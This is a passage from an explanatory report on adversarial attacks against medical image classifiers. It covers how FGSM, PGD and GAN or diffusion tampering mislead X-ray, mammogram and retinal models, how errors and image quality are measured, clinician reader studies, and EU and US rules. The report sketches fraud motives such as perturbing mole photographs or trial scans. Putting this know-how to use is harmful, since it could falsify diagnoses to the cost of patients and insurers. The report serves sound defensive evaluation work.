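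The audit also tested simple defences at the same ε. Blurring the attacked images with a Gaussian filter reduced accuracy to 34.7%, about what guessing would give with three classes. The researchers infer that blurring destroyed the fine texture the network relied on. Blurring the clean images would have tested this, because accuracy on those should also collapse if the explanation is right. A majority vote over five flipped or shifted copies of each image raised accuracy to 72.7%, or 17 more correct labels than with no defence, but the attack did not take the vote into account. The researchers state that fine-tuning the network on attacked images for five steps also failed, but their results table omits this defence.

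### Confidence and decision thresholds

A hospital might accept a classifier's label only when its confidence, the probability it assigns to that label, is high, and send the other images to a doctor. This protects patients if attacked images receive low confidence. *Is artificial intelligence vulnerable to cyberattacks?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, lists confidence figures for a chest X-ray model whose accuracy and AUC match those of Finlayson and colleagues' model. Average confidence was 96.1% on clean images and 100% under white-box PGD, when every label was wrong. Under transferred PGD, accuracy was 15.1%, but average confidence was still 92.6%. Sending only low-confidence images to a doctor would have missed most of these errors.

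FGSM sometimes produces less confident mistakes. In the four-pixel example from the theory section, a budget of 0.06 lowered the probability of disease to 0.49, so the classifier was 51% confident in its wrong answer. With a budget of 0.3, it would be 83% confident. A confidence rule might therefore catch a faint one-step attack and miss a stronger one.

The decision threshold determines which kind of error an attack causes. Suppose an attack lowers a diseased patient's probability from 0.82 to 0.30 and raises a healthy patient's from 0.10 to 0.35. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses the disease and raises no false alarm. At 0.2, it detects the disease but also flags the healthy patient. The errors measured in an experiment at the default threshold can therefore differ from those at a hospital that uses another threshold.

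*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, published in August 2026, used a threshold of 0.5 for a classifier that detected only atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). For classifiers with 15 outputs, the researchers chose the threshold for each output that gave the highest F1 score on validation images. This is more realistic than using 0.5 throughout, but the F1 score doesn't account for how dangerous each disease is, so a missed pneumothorax counts the same as a missed hernia.

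### Several findings on one X-ray

An attack on a classifier with 15 outputs can remove a finding, replace it with another or add a false one. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* shows examples of each. FGSM changed an X-ray labelled "effusion" (fluid around the lung) to "no finding", while an attack that used an image generator changed it to "emphysema". FGSM also hid an infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung. It left three normal X-rays correctly labelled, whereas PGD gave each of them one or more false diseases. These five examples were chosen, so they can't be used to estimate how often each error happens.

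The study counted an attack on a multi-disease classifier as successful if the classifier missed every disease in the original labels, whatever else it predicted. Changing "effusion" to "no finding" therefore counts the same as changing it to "emphysema", although the patient in the second case is more likely to get a doctor's attention. If an X-ray has two diseases and the classifier still detects one, the attack counts as a failure, even if the missed disease is the more urgent one.

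### Weighting errors by severity

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) through mild, moderate and severe to 4 (proliferative, with abnormal new blood vessels). Mistaking grade 4 for grade 3 is less serious than mistaking it for grade 0. Quadratic weighted kappa takes this into account. *DR|GRADUATE* (2019), which describes a retinopathy grading network, defines it as

κ = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)² / (C − 1)²

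Here O_ij is the number of images of grade j that the model labels as grade i, E_ij is the number expected if predictions and true grades were unrelated, and C is the number of grades. With five grades, a one-grade error has a weight of 1/16 and a four-grade error has a weight of 1. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Many screening programmes only need to know whether to refer a patient. *Blindness (Diabetic Retinopathy) Severity Scale Detection* (2021) counts grades 0 and 1 as negative and grades 2 to 4 as positive when it calculates sensitivity and specificity. The table applies both methods to an invented test set of 20 patients per grade and a classifier that made no errors before the attack. Each attack causes 40 errors.

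| What the attack does | Accuracy | κ | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swaps half of grades 0 and 1, and half of grades 3 and 4 | 60% | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| Swaps half of grades 0 and 4, and half of grades 1 and 3 | 60% | 0.00 | 67% | 50% |
| Swaps all of grades 1 and 2 | 60% | 0.90 | 67% | 50% |

Accuracy does not distinguish the attacks. Kappa penalizes swapping grades 1 and 2 only lightly, although a third of the patients who need a referral would not get one. Sensitivity and specificity capture this error, but they treat a missed grade 4 the same as a missed grade 2. Kappa also gives overgrading and undergrading the same weight, and *DR|GRADUATE* warns that the most common grades dominate kappa when the grades are unbalanced, as in retinopathy screening.

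Both papers used these scores to assess grading without an attack. Attack studies rarely use them. *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading* (2020) compared FGSM and other attacks on five-grade classifiers but measured their effect by success rate, which counts a change from grade 4 to 3 the same as a change from 4 to 0.

A hospital could instead assign its own weight to each type of error. Suppose a missed disease counts as 10 points, a confusion between diseases as 3 and a false alarm as 1. The COVID-19 classifier's total on its 150 test images would then rise from 40 points before the attack to between 123 and 228 under attack, depending on how many of the 15 mislabelled pneumonia images were missed disease and how many were confusions between diseases. The number of errors rose 3.6-fold, while the total would rise between 3- and 5.7-fold. These weights are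 invented, and different ones could change which of two models looks safer.

### What image-quality scores measure

The harm from these errors also depends on whether anyone would notice that the image had been altered. Papers often call a perturbation imperceptible because the researchers could not see it themselves, as in the COVID-19 audit, which relied on visual inspection. Balli and colleagues also use the term for FGSM perturbations that changed up to about 75% of their model's ratings. Other studies use numerical scores, most often PSNR and SSIM.

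The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared difference (MSE) between the original and altered pixels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE)

A higher PSNR, measured in decibels, means a smaller change to the image. If no clipping occurs, FGSM changes every pixel by exactly ε, so the MSE is ε² and the PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(L/ε), where L is the largest possible pixel value. In an 8-bit image, that is 48 dB for a change of one grey level and 30 dB for eight, whatever the image shows. Random noise that adds or subtracts ε at each pixel gives the same PSNR as the attack.

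The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the images in small windows and averages the results. For windows x and y it is

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

where μ is the mean brightness, σ² the variance, σ_xy the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. If the perturbation has a mean of zero within the window and no correlation with the image there, the formula simplifies to

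SSIM ≈ (2σ² + C₂) / (2σ² + ε² + C₂)

For an 8-bit image, C₂ is usually 58.5. A perturbation of eight grey levels then scores 0.51 in a smooth area where the pixel standard deviation is two levels, and 0.97 in a textured area where the standard deviation is 30. SSIM therefore partly accounts for how texture hides noise.

The same budget can also be more visible on some kinds of image than on others. Bortsova and colleagues found that perturbations of ε = 0.02, or about 2.5 grey levels, were subtle but already visible on chest X-rays, and almost imperceptible on retinal photographs and tissue slides. Texture may explain the difference for tissue slides, but retinal photographs, like chest X-rays, have large smooth areas.

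Neither PSNR nor SSIM can show that an image has kept its diagnostic content. Suppose someone erases a 5 × 5-pixel lung nodule from a 224 × 224 X-ray by changing each of its pixels by 60 grey levels. PSNR is about 46 dB, better than the 42 dB for an FGSM perturbation of two grey levels, which would leave the nodule visible. The average SSIM would still be about 0.995 even if SSIM fell to zero in every window that overlaps the nodule, because only 0.5% of the 11 × 11-pixel windows do.

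The two scores also largely duplicate each other. For vision transformers, Curl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between SSIM and PSNR across attack settings. PSNR and the Euclidean length of the perturbation ranked the settings in exactly opposite order, as expected, because both depend on the squared pixel differences. Attack success had almost no correlation with any of these three measures (between −0.03 and 0.05). Curl and colleagues conclude that success rate alone is not an adequate measure of robustness. Their conclusion is sound, but the lack of correlation is weak evidence for it, because their success rates also count images that the model misclassified before the attack.

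*Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) proposes a measure more sensitive to faint changes. It compares the distributions of radiomic features (numerical descriptions of brightness, shape and texture) in two sets of images. In tests on seven medical image collections, the distance detected FGSM attacks and reflected their severity, even though the perturbations were practically invisible. This could help a hospital notice that a batch of images has changed, but it would not show whether a tumour remained visible in any of them.

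### An X-ray study with clinician ratings

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (August 2026) combined classifier results, image-quality scores and a clinician's judgement. Its main attack adds noise to an encoded X-ray and reconstructs the image with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that follows a text prompt. The attacker adjusts the numerical encoding of the prompt until the classifier makes a mistake, leaving the generator and classifier unchanged. The researchers compared this method with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack on three convolutional networks. The table gives the results as AUC.

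| Task and attack | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atelectasis, no attack | 0.793 | 0.756 | 0.678 |
| Atelectasis, FGSM | 0.499 | 0.733 | 0.649 |
| Atelectasis, diffusion | 0.389 | 0.565 | 0.403 |
| Multiple diseases, no attack | 0.832 | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| Multiple diseases, FGSM | 0.523 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| Multiple diseases, diffusion | 0.488 | 0.453 | 0.444 |

FGSM reduced the multi-disease classifiers to near-chance performance but barely affected two of the three atelectasis classifiers. Those two also withstood PGD, with AUCs of 0.745 and 0.663. White-box PGD did far more damage to other undefended X-ray models, so the settings here may have been too weak, or the perturbations may have come from a different network. Either way, the results do not show that the diffusion attack is stronger than a well-run gradient attack.

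The FGSM images had an average SSIM of 0.516, compared with 0.812 for PGD and 0.908 for the diffusion attack. The researchers describe conspicuous noise across the FGSM X-rays. By the approximation above, an SSIM of 0.516 corresponds to a budget of about ten grey levels if neighbouring pixels have a standard deviation of five. A smaller budget would have made the FGSM images look much cleaner, so this comparison is weak evidence about the image quality of faint one-step attacks.

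Two other scores, for which lower is better, gave the same ranking. LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal representations of the two images, was 0.805 for FGSM and 0.167 for the diffusion attack. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares whole sets of images in a similar way, was 146 for FGSM and 51 for the diffusion attack.

Blurring the FGSM images raised AUC slightly, from 0.523 to 0.536. In the COVID-19 audit, blurring cut accuracy almost to chance, and the difference suggests that the audit's result was specific to its network or procedure. Training with 75% adversarial images raised AUC under FGSM to 0.581, still far below the clean result.

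The clinician assessed only the diffusion images. The attack left the clinician's interpretation unchanged for 95.9% of images in the atelectasis task and 73.8% in the multi-disease task. Because the interpretation changed for roughly one multi-disease image in four, a classifier that gave such an image a new label may have described the altered image correctly, even though the label did not fit the patient.

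The ratings apparently came from one person, and the researchers recommend repeating the assessment with several radiologists. Readers also judge the same X-ray differently when they see it twice, so a second reading of the unaltered images would show how many of the changes came from the attack. These percentages do not apply to FGSM, because the diffusion attack redraws the image, whereas FGSM adds noise over the existing anatomy.

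### Do clinicians notice the perturbation?

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested whether noise from PGD attacks is visible. They attacked three tiles from kidney cancer slides at 50 strengths between 0 and 0.5 and asked one doctor, who did not know the strengths, whether each tile contained detectable noise. They fitted a logistic curve to the answers and estimated a detection threshold of ε = 0.19 for noise computed on a ResNet-50 and 0.13 for noise computed on a vision transformer. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, these are about 48 and 33 grey levels.

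Such high thresholds are hard to reconcile with the 2.5 grey levels that Bortsova and colleagues could see on X-rays. Tissue texture may have hidden the noise, or the doctor, with no original for comparison, may have accepted some noise as normal. If the researchers applied ε after ImageNet normalisation, the thresholds would be only about 11 and 7 grey levels. Their main attacks used ε = 0.0015 at most, nearly 90 times smaller than the lower threshold, so those attacks were almost certainly invisible on either scale.

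Of the two networks, the vision transformer was harder to fool at small perturbation budgets, and the noise that fooled it was easier to see, perhaps because it lined up with the borders of the image patches. Both differences put an attacker at a disadvantage, but with one doctor and three tiles, they could easily be due to chance.

Visible noise does not always prevent a correct diagnosis. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) asked a pathologist to diagnose images instead of looking for noise. They used PGD to attack a network that detected tumour cells in breast tissue with 89% accuracy, and chose 20 tumour images that the network had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The pathologist, who did not know the true labels, looked at two copies of each original and each attacked image. The pathologist recognised the tumour in 17 of the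 20 originals in one set of copies and 18 in the other, and in 18 of the 20 attacked images in both sets.

The network got all 20 attacked images wrong, so this is direct evidence that an attack can fool a program and leave a specialist's diagnosis intact. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for 18 correct diagnoses out of 20 runs from 70% to 97%. Every image also contained a tumour, so a pathologist who always answered "tumour" would have scored 20 out of 20, and the test cannot show whether the attack would cause false alarms.

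### Images that change the anatomy

Radiologists face a harder task when an attacker adds signs of disease to an image or removes them. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to remove cancers from mammograms or insert them. A GAN trains one network to create images and another to tell them from real ones. Before the attack, a classifier correctly labelled 44 of 74 cancer images and 319 of 364 negative ones. The altered versions changed its answer on 42 of those 44 and 209 of those 319.

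Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and said whether each was real or fake. They were not asked for a diagnosis. Afterwards, they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, with the differences displayed, before judging another 440 mammograms.

| Radiologist's experience | Fakes spotted, before training | Real images recognised, before training | Fakes spotted, after training | Real images recognised, after training |
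| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

This kind of training is an unreliable defence, because only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years' experience spotted more fakes but also rejected more real mammograms, by about the same amount, which suggests a greater readiness to answer "fake" rather than a better ability to tell the two apart. The least experienced radiologist got worse at finding fakes.

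Zhou and colleagues explain that these results do not carry over to FGSM because added noise leaves the visible signs of disease unchanged. A radiologist can therefore see that the classifier's answer does not fit the image. But when a GAN has removed the signs of cancer from an image, the radiologist and the classifier may both call the breast healthy. FGSM is thus less dangerous where a radiologist reads every image independently than where the classifier decides which images a radiologist sees first or at all.

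FGSM researchers could borrow questions that radiologists answered in two other studies of altered anatomy. In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018), three radiologists rated how likely they would be to recall each patient and whether the image was real. In *CT-GAN* (2019), which inserted lung cancers into CT scans, the radiologists agreed that about a third of the fake cancers required immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all of them required follow-up treatment or a referral. Judgments about patient care come closer to measuring harm than a changed label does, because they identify what would have happened to the patient next.

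### What a comparison between models should report

Two classifiers with the same accuracy under attack can differ in nearly everything that matters to patients. Once the attack conditions are matched, a useful comparison would report at least the following:

- A table of true against predicted labels, in counts, before the attack and at each budget. Anyone can then calculate missed diseases, false alarms and confusions.
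- Sensitivity and specificity at a threshold fixed in advance on unattacked images, with confidence intervals and the expected errors per 1,000 patients at a realistic disease rate.
- For graded diseases, weighted kappa together with the number of patients who cross the line for referral or treatment.
- For X-rays with several findings, separate counts of hidden, substituted and added findings, with urgent diseases listed individually.
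- The model's confidence in its wrong labels.
- SSIM or PSNR at each budget, to describe the size of the change, and clinicians' diagnoses of the original and attacked images.

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* offers a suitable design for the clinicians' part of an FGSM study, although it tested blurring instead of attacks. Ten radiologists read the same 720 mammogram examinations and decided whether each breast contained a cancer. The researchers blurred each examination to a different degree for each radiologist, so they could measure the effect of blur without showing anyone the same case twice. An FGSM study could vary the perturbation budget instead of the blur.

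A reader study should also show radiologists the classifier's output for some cases. Foote and colleagues' pathologist diagnosed the attacked images without seeing that output, and a doctor who sees a confident "no tumour" prediction beside the same image might not do as well.

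## Deployed systems: access, incidents and rules

In laboratory experiments, the attacker's program feeds the altered image directly to the classifier. Someone attacking a deployed system would need a way to get the image into it and a motive for doing so.

### What an attacker would need

An attacker needs the target model or a surrogate, a chance to change the image before classification, and a perturbation that still works after the software processes the file.

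A supplier normally keeps the weights of a commercial product private, so mostly insiders could carry out a white-box attack. Outsiders would need a surrogate model similar to the target. Finlayson and colleagues expected that peer review and regulatory approval would push developers to publish their architectures, which would make a good surrogate easier to build.

The most likely attackers handle medical images as part of their job, which makes access to the images less of an obstacle. A doctor may send a skin photograph to an insurer's classifier, and a company running a drug trial may send scans to a regulator's classifier. Neither has to break into the computer that runs the model to alter an image.

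Image processing can also remove the perturbation. Suppose the software shrinks an X-ray from 2,240 to 224 pixels wide by averaging each block of 10 × 10 pixels. If an attacker shifts each pixel up or down by one grey level, and the signs are unrelated, the block's average changes by only about a tenth of a level. Rounding to 8 bits could then erase the change. An attacker who does not know how a product prepares its images may therefore fail even with a good surrogate.

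Two features of medicine help the attacker. Hospitals take images in standard positions and at standard exposures, so a perturbation, unlike one on a road sign, does not have to work under changing light and angles. Hospitals are also slow to update software. Finlayson and colleagues note that in 2013 most American hospitals still used diagnosis codes from 1978, although the successor had come out in 1990. A known weakness in a classifier could similarly go unfixed for years.

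### Money as a motive

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science* by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), makes the fullest case that someone would want to attack these systems. It starts with American medical billing, where insurers process billions of claims a year and increasingly use machine learning to look for fraud. Doctors and hospitals already shape their claims to get past these checks. Some bill for a more expensive service than the one they provided, which is called upcoding. The article puts medical fraud as a whole at $250 billion.

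Other adjustments are harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society advised doctors treating patients with obesity not to bill for metabolic syndrome, because insurers were likely to reject that combination, and to bill instead for its component diseases, such as high blood pressure. Doctors who follow this advice submit only true codes, but they choose them to get the claim approved.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expect the same contest to spread to images. Suppose an insurer pays for mole removal only if a classifier labels the mole malignant. Fraudsters might first submit photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer then checks that each photograph belongs to the right patient, they might instead add imperceptible perturbations to photographs of the patient's own mole. Borderline moles would suit them best, because experts disagree about those and a human reviewer could not easily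 prove the label wrong.

Drug trials could offer larger rewards. If a regulator let an algorithm measure tumours before and after treatment, a company could perturb only the later scans to make its drug look effective. Finlayson and colleagues' 2018 paper cites an estimate that the median cancer drug earned $1.67 billion within about four years of approval.

The billing evidence is strong, but it concerns codes and written records. It shows that people manipulate what they send to an insurer's software, but not whether they would ever need to compute a gradient.

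### Cheaper ways to cheat

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already questioned whether real attackers would restrict themselves to tiny perturbations. They pointed out that, in the then-popular example of a road sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it, knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and always works. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example.

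A doctor who wants a particular label from a classifier can take several photographs and submit one that gets it, instead of altering an image. Suppose the classifier wrongly calls a harmless mole malignant in one photograph out of ten. If the errors were independent, a doctor who took ten photographs would have a 65% chance of getting at least one labeled malignant. Photographs of the same mole resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower, but the method takes almost no effort and every image is genuine.

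In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), published on the same day as the *Science* article, Finlayson conceded much of this. He did not think attacks on imaging systems were "that realistic today", because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers to approve anything. He expected legal and moral concerns to deter doctors from submitting another patient's image, but thought many would be comfortable rotating an image or choosing the most favourable one. He also thought people were unlikely to use such attacks to injure patients, and compared them with pacemaker hacks, which had been possible for over a decade but which few people had wanted to carry out.

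The main argument for perturbing an image rather than swapping it is that perturbation preserves the patient's identity. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or search for duplicates. Either check would catch many substitutions but miss an FGSM perturbation. Either would also miss a carefully chosen genuine photograph, which carries much less legal risk. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe adding adversarial noise to a diagnostic image as overt fraud.

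A gradient-sign attack therefore makes financial sense only when the classifier's output determines something valuable, the recipient checks identities, and no genuine image of the patient can produce the desired result. The trial scenario comes closest to meeting these conditions, because the company would need to shift many patients' results in one direction, and a strict protocol might leave it few images to choose from.

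### Fingerprinting images at capture

A hospital or insurer could make tampering detectable without changing the classifier. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues propose that the system compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, when the image is captured and store it securely. Changing one pixel by one grey level changes a cryptographic hash, so an investigator could detect even the faintest FGSM perturbation by comparing the stored hash with a new hash of the file, regardless of the classifier's weights or the attacker's method.

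The hash protects an image only from changes made after the device computes it. In their 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, visible patterns that cover part of an image and work on almost any picture. Patches computed on a separate model cut accuracy below 10% on retinal, chest and skin images, while patches made from real images of the target class left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%. A patch can already be in view when the camera takes the picture, and the hash would then match. FGSM cannot work this way because it needs the finished image to compute the gradient.

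*Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (Slee, 2019) objects to the proposal on other grounds. Slee argues that doctors also manipulate inputs to correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that nobody can reliably tell these workarounds from attacks when the true diagnosis is uncertain. In his view, hash checks would block both and turn doctors into supervised data-entry clerks. He adds that the *Science* article concentrates on cheating by doctors and neglects insurers, who profit when software denies a claim.

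His objection is stronger for billing codes than for images. A hash would stop a doctor from altering a finished scan, but the doctor could still take another one, add a written opinion or appeal. Slee's point about insurers matters more for the design of the check, because if the insurer holds the only copy of the original hash, the patient's doctor cannot prove that the insurer changed the image.

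### The incident record

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in a March 2019 policy article that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. Their statement was not based on a search of hospital records, and it predates many of the classifiers now on sale.

More recent statements come from network security research on attacks against programs that detect intruders in computer traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that a group of academic and industry researchers led by Apruzzese could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about intrusion detection and argues that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

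None of these works documents a confirmed gradient-based attack on a clinical imaging system. The evidence from network intrusion detection applies only partly to medicine. Intruders rarely have access to a detector's weights, and the same is true of most people who might attack a hospital's classifier. But network traffic must follow technical rules that limit how an attacker can change it, whereas almost any small change to a pixel leaves a valid image. Doctors and trial companies, unlike intruders, are also authorised users of the system.

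Radiologists would notice if a classifier suddenly mislabelled half its X-rays, so the lack of reported cases is good evidence against frequent, destructive attacks, but it is poor evidence against a few targeted ones. Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 images a year and gets 5% of them wrong. It makes about 500 ordinary errors, and chance alone moves that total up or down by about 22 in a typical year. Ten successful attacks would not stand out from this variation, even if someone checked every label. Staff who found one of the ten would probably record it as a software error unless they had the original file to compare.

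Criminals do not need to fool a classifier to steal patient records or lock a hospital's computers for ransom, so ordinary hospital breaches are not evidence about FGSM. They are relevant only because an intruder who can alter stored files meets one requirement of an image attack.

Demonstrations of tampered scans are also separate. *Jekyll* (2021) used generative models to make visible changes to medical images that could mislead both a doctor and a classifier. Like the CT scans with inserted cancers, these images show false anatomy. These laboratory demonstrations show how a forger could change a diagnosis whether or not the hospital uses an AI product.

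### Research models and commercial products

In the best-known medical experiments, Finlayson, Ma, Bortsova and Ghaffari Laleh, with their respective colleagues, attacked networks they had trained themselves, so the accuracy figures do not describe products. Finlayson and colleagues modelled their networks on prominent published systems, and their results on clean images were fairly close to the published ones, but a similar clean AUC does not imply similar accuracy under attack.

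A product also includes software around the network. This software may reject poor images, combine several networks or average over several views, and it applies the manufacturer's threshold. A fair test would attack the complete system in the version that hospitals use. The manufacturer is best placed to do this because it has the weights. If an outside laboratory tried only a transfer attack and it failed, that would not show that the product was robust, because the laboratory's surrogate model might have been a poor match for the product's network.

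In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) claims that hospitals deploy clinical models without formal adversarial testing, but he cites general papers on medical machine learning rather than a survey of manufacturers. In his June 2026 experiment, AI agents calculated a security score with a 35% weight on FGSM. The experiment used classifiers of numerical tables, so its results do not directly apply to images.

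### European rules

The EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning adversarial examples by name. As worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page in April 2026, the Act requires manufacturers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Security measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model fail.

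The article does not specify FGSM or any other attack, and it sets no perturbation budget or minimum accuracy under attack. Manufacturers must declare accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but the text does not expressly require them to declare accuracy under attack. A hospital could therefore receive complete instructions and still be unable to compare the product's robustness with that of competing products.

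It is also unclear whether Article 15 covers attacks by insiders. The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses, which may not include a doctor who is entitled to submit images or a company that supplies its own trial scans. However, the separate passage on adversarial examples does not specify who made them.

Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and want harmonised standards and measurement methods to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research. A harmonised standard is a technical document that manufacturers can follow to show compliance with the law. It could name attacks and explain how to report the results, which Article 15 leaves open. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement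 methods.

Those standards were late. Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm's briefing, cites their absence as a key reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the postponement law. The National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm COBALT, the requirements now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

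In addition to a delay, the industry body MedTech Europe (2026) wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through the existing medical device regulations alone, and the European Parliament proposed a change in that direction. The final agreement kept medical devices under the Act's high-risk rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only a narrow group may be exempt, such as certain low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves.

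### US rules

American law addresses the problem through general cybersecurity rules. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of internet-capable devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components. The FDA's guidance on cybersecurity in premarket submissions recommends working out who might attack a device and how (threat modelling) and having specialists try to break in (penetration testing).

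The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software is more specific, listing model evasion, the category that includes FGSM, among the threats manufacturers should consider. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, and neither document calls for a gradient-sign test or sets a pass mark.

Requiring classifiers to pass only an FGSM test would offer little protection, because a classifier with catastrophic overfitting or gradient masking could pass it. A useful requirement would have to specify the perturbation budget and pixel scale and include stronger attacks.
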